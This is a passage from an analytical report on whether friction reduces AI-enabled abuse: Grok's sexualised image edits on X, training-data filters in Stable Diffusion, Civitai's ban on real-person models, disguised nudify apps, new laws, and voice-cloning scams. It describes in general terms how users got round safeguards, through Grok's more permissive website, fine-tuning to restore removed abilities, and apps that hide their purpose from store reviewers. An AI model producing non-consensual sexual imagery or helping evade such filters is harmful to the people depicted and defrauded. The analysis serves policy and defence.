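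It may also have changed what seemed acceptable. A public request ought to raise *d*, the disgrace if others find out in the opening formula, because everyone can see who made it. People still made huge numbers of requests. But *d* may be close to zero when the owner of the site has just posted a bikini picture of himself and dozens of strangers are making the same request in the same thread.

Instant publication instead raised *v*, what the fake is worth to its maker. Someone who wants to humiliate a woman gets little from a picture that only he sees. In CIR's sample, 98% of the requests about women were sexual, compared with 66% of those about men, where many users wanted the target to look fat, disgusting or ridiculous. Such harassment needs an audience, so easier distribution explains this part of the episode at least as well as the drop in effort and skill does.

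The choice of victims also suggests that distribution was the main cause. If ease of production were the main cause, private people should be prominent among the victims, as they are on 4chan. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, while celebrities, content creators, politicians and adult performers together made up about 60%. Musk was among the most frequent targets, though about 81% of all targets appeared to be women. The figure for private individuals is unreliable because the AI model that sorted people into these roles was right only 52% of the time, and the researchers think the figure is too low. The data also date from after the fee was introduced, and the people who joined in during the first week of January may have picked different targets.

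The January counts don't show how many people were making requests, which is the number that matters most for the argument about effort. The Delft study counted users, but only for the later period. Of 19,998 people who had Grok make an image, 839 were responsible for the confirmed cases. Of those, 669 appeared only once. The other 170 were responsible for 56% of the cases, and nine of them for a fifth of all cases. Since the researchers saw only a sample of conversations, some of those who appeared once will have made other requests.

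This would be expected if a fee and a filter had driven off casual users and left a few persistent ones. But on most websites, a few people do most of the posting anyway. A count of users from the first week of January would help distinguish between these explanations.

Other companies' image generators could have made such pictures if their makers had allowed it. CIR points out that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana had basic filters and were "far less visibly abused at scale". Their abuse may also have been less visible because neither tool automatically posts its results on a social network. Still, the comparison suggests that Grok's users faced so little friction partly because xAI had added less of it than its competitors.

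### The argument over the fee

To critics, the fee made matters worse in principle. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that X had merely made the creation of unlawful images "a premium service", Nolan reported. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, called the fee "the monetisation of abuse". It granted that the fee might slightly reduce the number of images and make offenders easier to trace, but said that being able to trace them was little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction.

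CIR shared the worry about paid abuse but thought a fee could be useful. Subscribers have to give billing details, which makes it easier to identify those who misuse the tool and harder for them to open new accounts after a ban. X accepts some payments in cryptocurrency, which weakens this safeguard, but CIR argued that a fee still makes misuse much harder for a casual user. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert whom Nolan interviewed, was not convinced, because people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also objected that tracing offenders helps only after the image has been made.

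CIR's data suggest that a lack of identification was not the main problem. Without any billing records, its researchers found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 most active accounts, spread over at least ten countries, though users can disguise where they are. Fourteen of the 20 had joined before 2025, so most were not throwaway accounts set up for the purpose. X already knew a good deal about these people, and how it used that information mattered more than having their card numbers would.

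Like the training time in the opening section, a monthly subscription fee stays the same however many pictures someone makes. At $8 a month, the price Nolan mentions, someone who makes one picture pays $8 for it and someone who makes 400 pays two cents each. The fee therefore deters people acting on a passing impulse but hardly affects persistent users, and it added nothing for people who already subscribed. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and whose photographs users had altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified and that the fee was "not effective at all".

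St. Clair was describing the people who targeted her, and they may well have been more determined than most. The fee probably deterred the casual majority, at least on X. A charge for each image, or a daily limit, would have affected habitual users more.

### The app and the website stayed open

The fee and the block applied to Grok inside X. In January anyone could still make pictures on Grok's separate website without logging in or paying. A member of CIR's staff used it to edit a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini. AI Forensics found that the website and app would produce far more explicit material than Grok's account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts.

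Users who found the X account closed to them therefore had a free, easy-to-reach and more permissive substitute. Nobody seems to have counted how many people moved to it, though a count would help to separate the explanations for the fall on X. If people mainly wanted the pictures, most should have gone to the website, and the fall would be largely displacement. But many would have stopped if they mainly wanted to post the pictures under someone's photograph for others to see, because they would have had to download each one from the website and upload it to X themselves.

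Some abuse certainly continued on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a *Wired* investigation in June 2026 found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible there. This shows that the safeguards were incomplete, but not how many people were getting past them.

### What regulators have done

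Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia did so the next day, before X announced its own block. Other authorities opened investigations, but by early December 2026 the two largest European investigations had not led to a decision.

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its case on January 12. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On February 3 it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law restricts what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots. So the investigation covers Grok's account on X but not the website, where its output was more explicit.

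On October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator had found a gap in X's age checks for pornography, and that X had fixed the gap, which was unrelated to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had reached no finding on intimate images and promised another update by the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok had continued to make sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented.

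The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. On January 26, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X did this properly before it built Grok into the site (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

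The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued X, its parent company SpaceX and other Musk businesses on November 23 under consumer protection law. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that the people who make sexualized images with it should be prosecuted. According to Clubic, SpaceX had earlier told investors that its legal risks from Grok exceeded €460 million.

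The European Union has also passed a law banning AI nudification systems, which applies from December 2, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems built to make non-consensual sexual images and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use. The second part should cover a general-purpose tool like Grok's website, which British regulators could not reach. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one.

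## Stable Diffusion 2.0, Civitai and bans on nudify tools

X could put a fee and a block on Grok within days because Grok runs on xAI's own computers. A company that releases an open-weight model gives up that control, since anyone who has downloaded the files can keep using them unchanged. The company can alter the model before releasing it. After that, model-sharing websites can refuse to host some models, and app stores and governments can act against the finished tools.

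### Filtering the training images

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter meant to block sexual pictures. According to Kamachee and colleagues, none of this was a substantial barrier to misuse. The company couldn't enforce its terms against people running the model at home, who could easily switch the filter off. The model was trained on LAION-5B, an enormous collection of web images that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material.

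Stability AI removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Users can't undo this by switching off a filter. A model trained on few images of naked bodies is bad at generating them, so someone has to fine-tune it on sexual images before it can do this well.

Users soon complained, and one wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned the new version "because it can not generate any NSFW content" ("not safe for work"). The next major version, SDXL, followed in July 2023. Its technical report gave no details about sexual images in the training data, but Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had started including them again.

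They compared the three generations on Civitai, where people share pictures and models. The column for other variants in this table is calculated from the ratios they found of sexual to other variants, which were 0.49, 0.20 and 0.69.

| Version | Sexual images in training data | Sexual variants | Other variants (approximate) | Hits in three searches for sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Included | 37,075 | 75,700 | At least 179,345 |
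| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 186 | 930 | 128 |
| SDXL | Apparently included | 19,015 | 27,600 | At least 300,000 |

Version 1 of Stable Diffusion had 199 times as many sexual variants as version 2. But it also had about 81 times as many other variants, so most of the gap exists because few people built anything on version 2. Relative to other variants, sexual ones were about 2.45 times as common for version 1 as for version 2.

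The filter may also have caused version 2's general unpopularity. Many users wanted sexual images, and other users had good reason to follow them to whichever version had more add-ons. But another Reddit user said version 2 was poor for celebrities and artists too, so it had other faults. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or the community's preferences may have contributed.

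Even if the filter explains the whole difference, the figures don't show that fewer people made sexual fakes. People could keep using version 1, which was already on their computers and still worked. The 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 probably include many made after version 2 came out. If Stability AI had released version 2 unfiltered, some of the same people would presumably have built on that instead, and the total might have been much the same. The counts also cover all sexual content, most of which may not show real people.

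The filtered version came out only three months after version 1, but by then hobbyists were already building software that made it easier to teach a model what a particular person looks like. The software used a method that researchers had published in September 2022, which needed three to five pictures of the person. More than three years later, Cui and colleagues attributed 42.4% of the fully AI-generated sexual images on 4chan to SDXL and earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, filtered and unfiltered.

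A filter should do more good when no unfiltered version is in circulation. The closest example is OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022. OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got the model to produce some sexual pictures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make fakes of particular people on a large scale. OpenAI also kept the model on its own computers, so the filtering can't be the only reason.

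Video offers a less encouraging example. An open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba made 66.5% of the videos in the 4chan study, even though Alibaba says it filtered inappropriate material from all its training data. Alibaba describes this filtering in one sentence and did not answer Kamachee and colleagues' questions, so the filter may have been weak. Users may also have restored the missing ability by fine-tuning. If a training filter removes an ability, only one person has to do the work of restoring it. Once that person shares the result, everyone else can download it with no more effort than before. With Stable Diffusion, users had little reason to do that work, since version 1 already did what they wanted.

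Some newer methods are meant to make that repair harder. Developers can train a finished model to lose its ability to make sexual images, though users can partly reverse most versions of this with a little fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues describe one method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images and still let the model learn from harmless ones. They read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models, wrote to every developer, and found no sign that any of them used a similar method. Two developers said, without giving details, that they had filtered sexual material, and none reported testing what their model could do after being fine-tuned for misuse.

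### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Most people who share a fine-tuned model on Civitai upload an adapter, a small file that changes what a larger model produces. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined 221,304 adapters on the site in January 2025 and found that 33,804 of them (15.3%) were labelled as imitating a real person. Civitai encouraged such work with a leaderboard for users who made models of celebrities. It banned users from posting explicit pictures of real people on the site, but it could not control what they made with adapters they had downloaded.

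In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. A card processor had stopped serving the site, and new laws were coming. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai presented the decision in its announcement mainly as compliance with regulation. The news site 404 Media called it a "major blow to the nonconsensual AI porn ecosystem".

Users had copies of the banned models and organised an effort to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without consent, but according to Kamachee and colleagues, the company left some of these models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

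If Civitai removed about as many models as Wagner and Cetinic had counted in January, the 5,000 were some 15% of them. The other 85% did not necessarily disappear, because the ban did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Many of those models were probably duplicates or ones that few people wanted, and the volunteers may have saved the popular ones first.

Cui and colleagues later found another place where people could get deleted models. In early 2026, 4chan users were sharing links to 1,451 sexual models, and 98.7% of these links led to a single public archive, which the researchers don't name. Nearly all the models there had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. The original site had deleted 63.0% of them at least once, but they were still available to download.

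The 63% is the share of surviving models that had been deleted. The share of deleted models that survived would be a much better measure of whether deletion works, but calculating it would require a list of everything the two sites had removed. Cui and colleagues could only see models that someone had saved and that 4chan users thought worth sharing. Their data still show that anyone reading the right thread could reach about 900 deleted models with one click.

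Someone outside that community is less likely to come across them. Before the ban, a visitor to Civitai could search for an actress by name, compare example pictures and download a model of her. Now they have to know that the archive exists, or ask. Such a small inconvenience puts off people with a passing interest, but nobody seems to have measured how many gave up. Posts of sexual fakes on the three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied kept growing after May 2025, so the ban didn't produce an obvious drop in the total, though it might have slowed the growth.

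The ban probably did little for private individuals, since someone can fake a classmate from one photograph without a special model of her. It may mainly help women who became famous after May 2025, because makers no longer have a large, well-organised site on which to publish models of them. Cui and colleagues similarly urge sites to concentrate on stopping harmful models from being published.

A year after the ban, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often signal abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. The words include "realistic" and "girl", which appear in the names of many harmless models, so the results are weak evidence of how well Civitai enforces its rule.

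### App stores and the disguised apps

Apple and Google prohibit nudify apps and have repeatedly removed them after outsiders pointed them out. In early 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and each company took down dozens. The group's next investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, found that the stores' search suggestions led users to more such apps, and that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. In October the group found 135 apps that an imaginary 13-year-old could download.

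These counts show that new or overlooked apps were available every time the group searched, but not whether the removals worked, because the search terms and test accounts differed each time.

By October both the Apple and Google app stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". This stops a boy who searches for those words, but the stores still returned results for "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and many of those apps could also make fake nudes. Indicator's *most faceswap apps in the apple and google stores could be used* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps from the two stores and could make fake nudes with 109 of them.

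The apps that Apple and Google removed from their stores during the October investigation kept working on the test phones. Like Civitai's ban, removal therefore raises the effort for new users but doesn't affect existing ones.

Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment, the company changed its guidelines to explicitly ban apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery. It also tightened its rules against hidden features. The reason became clearer in early November, when *Wired* reported on a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains that looked like language tutors, workout coaches or pet-photo editors but under certain conditions opened a tool for making sexual fakes.

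When someone installs one of these apps, it contacts a server that controls whether it shows the harmless version or the sexual one. One apparent trigger for the sexual version was arriving through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026). An Apple employee reviewing the app would therefore see a workout coach. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) quotes Apple as saying that the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers changed the content afterwards. Apple removed 19 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026).

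The disguise is some evidence that the stores' rules have an effect, since developers would have little reason to build a fake workout coach if they could sell a nudify app openly. Hiding an app's purpose from reviewers also makes it hard for customers to find by searching, so the developers had to reach them through advertising.

However, such an advertisement requires even less effort from the person who sees it, who doesn't have to search for anything or even to have had the idea. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* that many of the advertisements came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it banned the operator of the disguised network in 2025. If the argument about weak motives is right, stopping these advertisements should prevent more abuse than removing an app that only a determined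 person could find.

### Laws against the tools

In the opening formula, a law that punishes people for making fakes raises *p* × *s*, the expected punishment. A law against the tools is meant to raise *e*, the effort, for people who don't expect to be punished. Most American states have chosen the first kind. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* examined 63 laws on sexual deepfakes that 44 states had passed by May 7, 2026, and only five of them explicitly dealt with technology companies. California's and New York's laws concern the platforms where fakes appear, as does the removal duty in the federal Take It Down Act. The other three concern the tools used to make them.

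The wording of these three laws affects which developers are liable. Tennessee made it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology designed to create the prohibited material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used to make a sexual deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. A company that builds a nudify app nobody uses might therefore break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. If someone makes a sexual deepfake with a general-purpose image generator that has poor safeguards, its developer might be liable in Arkansas but not in Tennessee. Texas made it a crime to create an intimate deepfake without consent, but exempted developers of publicly accessible AI software.

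Minnesota went further on May 7, 2026, when it passed a law against nudification. The law bars anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it or nudifying pictures for them. It doesn't cover the underlying AI models, so it doesn't restrict the developer of an open-weight model.

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would make it a crime to create or supply nudify tools. ISD still counted 163 nudify sites the following April. Existing rules had already affected Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic mention a 2025 decision to restrict access to the site in Britain.

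The European Union's ban is the broadest. It forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent, which must be explicit, freely given, specific and informed. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the full text. Providers must have safeguards, which can include safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

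The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that appeared to be offline was subject to Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member who has been a target of deepfakes, said, "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras" (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026)).

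One afternoon is far too soon to judge the law, but the Estonian exception suggests that it will be hard to enforce against operators who hide behind a web address registered outside Europe. A fine threatens them much less than it threatens a company with an office and a bank account in Europe, so regulators will have to reach them through the companies they depend on.

Many nudify websites rely on the same few companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites an audit of 85 such sites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or delivered content for 62 of them and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving sellers of these tools. Similarly, the European Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudify tools.

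### Whether open-weight models make friction pointless

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that these measures are too late because nobody can take back the open-weight models that already make sexual fakes. People who make this argument think a developer that filters its next model only sends users to a competitor's, and closing an app sends them to another.

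They reply that most people don't do everything they could with enough effort. Many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, and a teenager who can't find an app won't necessarily install an image model at home and learn to run it. Their evidence comes from online piracy, where free copies have been available for decades to anyone willing to look. They cite a 2023 study in which Smith found that legal sales rose by 11–14% after search engines removed links to pirated material. Danaher and colleagues concluded in 2017 that people also shifted towards legal sources when search engines merely moved pirate sites lower in the results.

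These studies are good evidence that a small obstacle can change what people do even when they can still get the forbidden thing. They don't show how many would-be makers of fakes an obstacle would stop. Suppose a film sells 1,000 legal copies while 1,000 people pirate it. A 12% rise in sales means 120 more copies, so about 12% of the pirates may have started paying. If 10,000 people had pirated it, the same 120 sales would account for only 1.2% of them. Other pirates may have given up without buying anything, and they don't appear in the sales figures.

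When a pirate site drops out of the search results, its users can pay a few dollars to watch the same film legally, and that alternative probably explains part of the effect. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful alternative and may search harder. But most makers in the surveys said they were curious or showing off, and a curious person can easily do something else instead.

When X added an image-editing feature to Grok, people had been able to download open-weight models for more than three years, and nudify sites had been selling fakes for about as long. The number of sexualised images still rose sharply once people could get one with a single reply. Publicity explains part of the rise, but some people who wanted such pictures had very probably not been making them before.

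The objection is stronger against some kinds of friction than others. Teenagers use an app or a website, so blocking searches, stopping advertisements or cutting off payments hinders them directly. Filtering the training data mainly hinders whoever runs the app, who has technical skill and a strong financial motive. One estimate puts the whole trade's revenue at more than $36 million. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, nobody has yet studied which models the nudify apps run on. If most of them use old unfiltered models, filtering a new one will affect their customers only if the new one makes noticeably better fakes.

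Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely used models shape what people build afterwards, so mistakes in them last. The training dataset LAION-5B appeared in March 2022, researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then developers had trained several generations of models on the original, and people still use some of them. This is a good reason to filter the first model that can do something new, but it applies less to later models with the same ability.

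### What lawful users lose

An image generator trained to draw naked people can draw a stranger who hasn't agreed to it, a life model who has, or a person who doesn't exist. Adults make a great deal of lawful sexual art and fiction with these tools. Filtering nudity out of the training data takes this ability away from all of them, and from illustrators and teachers who need accurate pictures of the human body. Kamachee and colleagues add that making a nude picture of a consenting person is likely to count as protected speech in some countries.

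They also avoid arguing against open-weight models as such. These models let researchers study AI systems independently, and they keep a few large companies from controlling the technology. Some precautions would burden small developers most. A large company can release a model in stages and watch how people misuse it before publishing the files, but a university group may not have the resources to do this.

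Civitai's ban was broad too. Most of the site's celebrity models were not tagged "sexy". Uploaders did not have to use the tag, but the ban must also have removed models that people used for satire, fan art and film posters. The ban came about partly because a payment company withdrew its service. A payment company can do this without showing that anyone broke the law or giving the site's users a hearing. People who welcome this ban may be less pleased when a card company objects to lawful material.

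A ban on nudify apps restricts lawful users much less, because such apps have few other uses. The European law still allows someone to nudify a picture of a person who has explicitly agreed, but a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A provider that wants to obey the law will therefore probably refuse all such requests, and the few people with a consenting subject would then have to take an ordinary photograph instead.

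General-purpose tools are harder to restrict, because a crude filter may also block swimwear, medical pictures and breastfeeding. But a tool can be useful without being able to undress people. Of the 155 face-swap apps that the Cornell and Georgetown researchers tested, 16 blocked some of their attempts to make a nude, and another 30 apparently blocked them all.

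## Cloned voices in scams and a political robocall

Long before anyone could clone a voice, swindlers phoned grandparents and pretended to be a grandchild in trouble. The caller might say "Grandma?" and wait for the victim to supply a name. Sobbing or a bad line explained why the voice sounded wrong. The caller then asked for bail money and begged the grandparent not to tell anyone. Sometimes an accomplice came on the line posing as a lawyer.

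The FTC (2018) said that people had reported losing $41 million in twelve months to callers posing as a friend or relative, up from $26 million the year before. Reported losses rose 58% at a time when hardly any of the callers can have had software that imitated a particular person's voice. The median loss was $2,000, but for people aged 70 and over who paid in cash it was $9,000. Some of them mailed the cash between the pages of a magazine, as the caller had told them to.

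One reader commented under the alert that a caller had told him his grandson was in jail, although he had no grandson. The fraudsters evidently knew nothing about him. They only had to keep dialling until they reached someone who had a grandson and was frightened enough to pay.

### What a clone needs

Voice-cloning software uses a model trained on recordings of many speakers. It computes a numerical description of a new voice from a short sample, then generates speech that fits the description. The user can type any sentence for it to speak. Some versions instead convert the user's own speech into the cloned voice during a call.

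In 2010 a Scottish company, CereProc, built an artificial voice for the film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his own to cancer. This was possible because Ebert had recorded hours of DVD commentary. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a model that needed only a three-second sample, and in 2024 OpenAI announced one that needed 15 seconds. Ordinary commercial products need little more. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes an experiment in which researchers used a commercial product to clone the voices of 12 people, half of whom had voice disorders, from about a minute of speech each.

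Most people who post videos online have published a minute of speech, and a voicemail greeting lasts longer than three seconds. Cloning a voice also takes little money or skill. When Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six cloning products in 2025, four made a custom clone for free and the other two charged $5 and $1. The user uploaded a recording and typed some text.

### The Biden robocall

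On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted he was behind the calls. He had been working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about them. Kramer said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI and that the operation cost him about $500. Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, made the recording for $150. Carpenter told NBC News that the work took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1, and that he hadn't known what Kramer intended to do with it.

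A skilled impersonator could have done this before voice cloning. Comedians had been imitating Biden on television for years, and in 2008 a Canadian radio comedian posing as the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, kept Sarah Palin on the phone for several minutes. A human mimic would not have added much to the cost either, because every call used the same recording. If there were 5,000 calls, Carpenter's fee comes to three cents a call, and a mimic who charged ten times as much would have cost 30 cents a call.

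A human mimic can refuse a job or talk to reporters. Kramer could have avoided that risk by using the software himself, but he asked Carpenter to make the recording, and Carpenter told the press how it had been done. Kramer also already knew how to send out thousands of calls, which an ordinary prankster would have found difficult. The low price of the recording therefore explains less of this case than it seems to.

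It is unclear whether the calls kept anyone at home. Biden won easily, even though his supporters had to write in his name. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, soon ruled that existing restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls also cover AI voices. It fined Kramer $6 million, and a telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million to settle. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

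### The theft from Arup

Early in 2024, someone posing as the chief financial officer of Arup, a British engineering firm, wrote to an employee in its Hong Kong office about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but a video meeting with fake versions of the officer and several colleagues allayed the suspicion. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

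The Arup meeting was apparently simpler than the opening section's example of a new capability, a live video call with someone else's face and voice. Hong Kong police concluded that the fraudsters had prepared the video beforehand from public recordings of the people in it. There was no real conversation, and the fraudsters sent further instructions by text message.

A gang had already carried out a similar fraud without AI. From 2015, it impersonated France's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, by telephone and on video calls, where one member wore a silicone mask and sat in a dimly lit imitation of a minister's office. The gang took more than €50 million from wealthy victims, including the Aga Khan. A gang like that could perhaps have robbed Arup too, but convincing masks for several people in one meeting would have been much harder to produce, particularly if the employee knew those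 people. So AI may have made this fake possible in practice, even though the parts of the fraud were old.

The fall in production cost probably isn't why someone attempted this theft. In the opening formula, *v* was about $25 million here, so the thieves would still have made an enormous profit if the video had cost them $100,000 and a month's work. The argument about cheap production assumes weak motives, which professional thieves don't have. Easier tools matter to them mainly because the same gang can attempt more thefts, though they also let less capable gangs compete. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, later tried making a live deepfake of himself with free software and said it took him about 45 minutes.

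### What the fraud figures count

Fraud losses have risen steeply since voice cloning became easy. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives total losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26% in a year. For the first time, the complaints also carried a label for AI.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Share that mention AI | Losses | Share in complaints that mention AI |
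|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 6.0% | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 0.5% | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 2.7% | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 0.8% | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 2.2% | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

The category of business email compromise covers frauds like the one at Arup, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a money transfer. Confidence and romance fraud includes the family-emergency scam.

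The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. It covers machine-written messages and fake celebrity videos as well as cloned voices, and it may cover people who lost money on a worthless "AI" trading program. It must also miss many cases, because victims who believed the voice was real, or assume a human actor was on the line, have no reason to mention AI. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI was involved. The breakdown by type accounts for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI, so the shares in the first four rows may be too low.

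Even with these faults, the figures are a reason not to blame cloning for the general rise. Complaints about government impersonation rose by some 15,000 in 2025, and only 260 of that year's complaints mentioned AI. Losses to business email compromise hardly changed between 2023 ($2.9 billion) and 2025 ($3.0 billion), although faking a boss's voice became much easier in that time. Companies may have improved their defences, which would hide some of the effect of cloning.

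The FBI reports losses of a little over $5 million in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which the caller pretends to be a loved one in an emergency. The figure appears in a passage on voice cloning, but some of the callers may not have used a clone. It is far less than the $41 million in the 2018 alert. The two agencies collect reports differently and the older figure covers more kinds of impersonation, so the comparison can't show that the scam has declined, though it gives no sign of a sharp rise either.

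The Federal Trade Commission's figures don't isolate cloned voices either, because the agency sorts reports by the type of fraud, how the scammer made contact and how the victim paid. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), people reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from more than $12 billion in 2024. Of this, $3.5 billion went to impostors of every kind. People most often named a text message as the first contact. A recent FTC alert (2026) describes texts that demand payment for unpaid road tolls, a scam that doesn't require a voice.

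The pattern of growth also doesn't fit well with an influx of new amateurs. A report on older Americans by the FTC (2025) shows that from 2020 to 2024 the number of people aged 60 and over who reported losing less than $10,000 rose by 39%, while the number who reported losing more than $100,000 rose by 351%. Many of the largest losses were to investment scams, which the FBI says are largely run by organised groups in Southeast Asia using the forced labour of trafficked people. This labour let the groups deceive people cheaply before they could automate the work. When older people lost money after a phone call, the caller had most often impersonated a business (40%) or the government (23%), which a caller can do with any confident voice.

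All these totals are also far below the real losses. The FTC cites research in which fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. If victims have become more willing to report, part of the rise in the totals comes from increased reporting rather than more fraud.

### Can listeners tell?

Fake voices were still fairly easy to recognise in a 2023 study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London, fooling fluent speakers of English and Mandarin about 27% of the time, according to Nautilus. Listeners who heard examples of fakes beforehand improved by less than 4%, and replaying the clips didn't help.

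Newer clones are more convincing. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners who compared a clone with the real person's voice judged the two to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly identified an AI-generated voice as artificial about 60% of the time.

The second figure means little without the share of real voices that people take for fakes, because a listener who called every voice artificial would score 100%. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a study in which listeners heard clones, real recordings and artificial voices that weren't based on anyone. The clones sounded just as realistic as the recordings. Live Science reported that listeners took 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. They were right about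 42% of the clones and 62% of the real voices, which averages 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) reported a slightly more hopeful result in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. Their participants distinguished real from AI-generated examples of both faces and voices significantly better than chance. But statistical significance means that the result is unlikely to be luck, and listeners who are right only slightly more than half the time can reach it if there are enough of them.

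These listeners were judging strangers, and they knew that some of the voices might be fake. A grandmother who has known her grandson's voice for 20 years might notice a wrong rhythm or an odd choice of words, but she isn't expecting a fake, the telephone removes some of the detail, and the caller is crying. To find out whether her familiarity with the voice outweighs these disadvantages, researchers would have to clone people's voices and telephone their families, which is hard to do ethically.

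### A relative's voice

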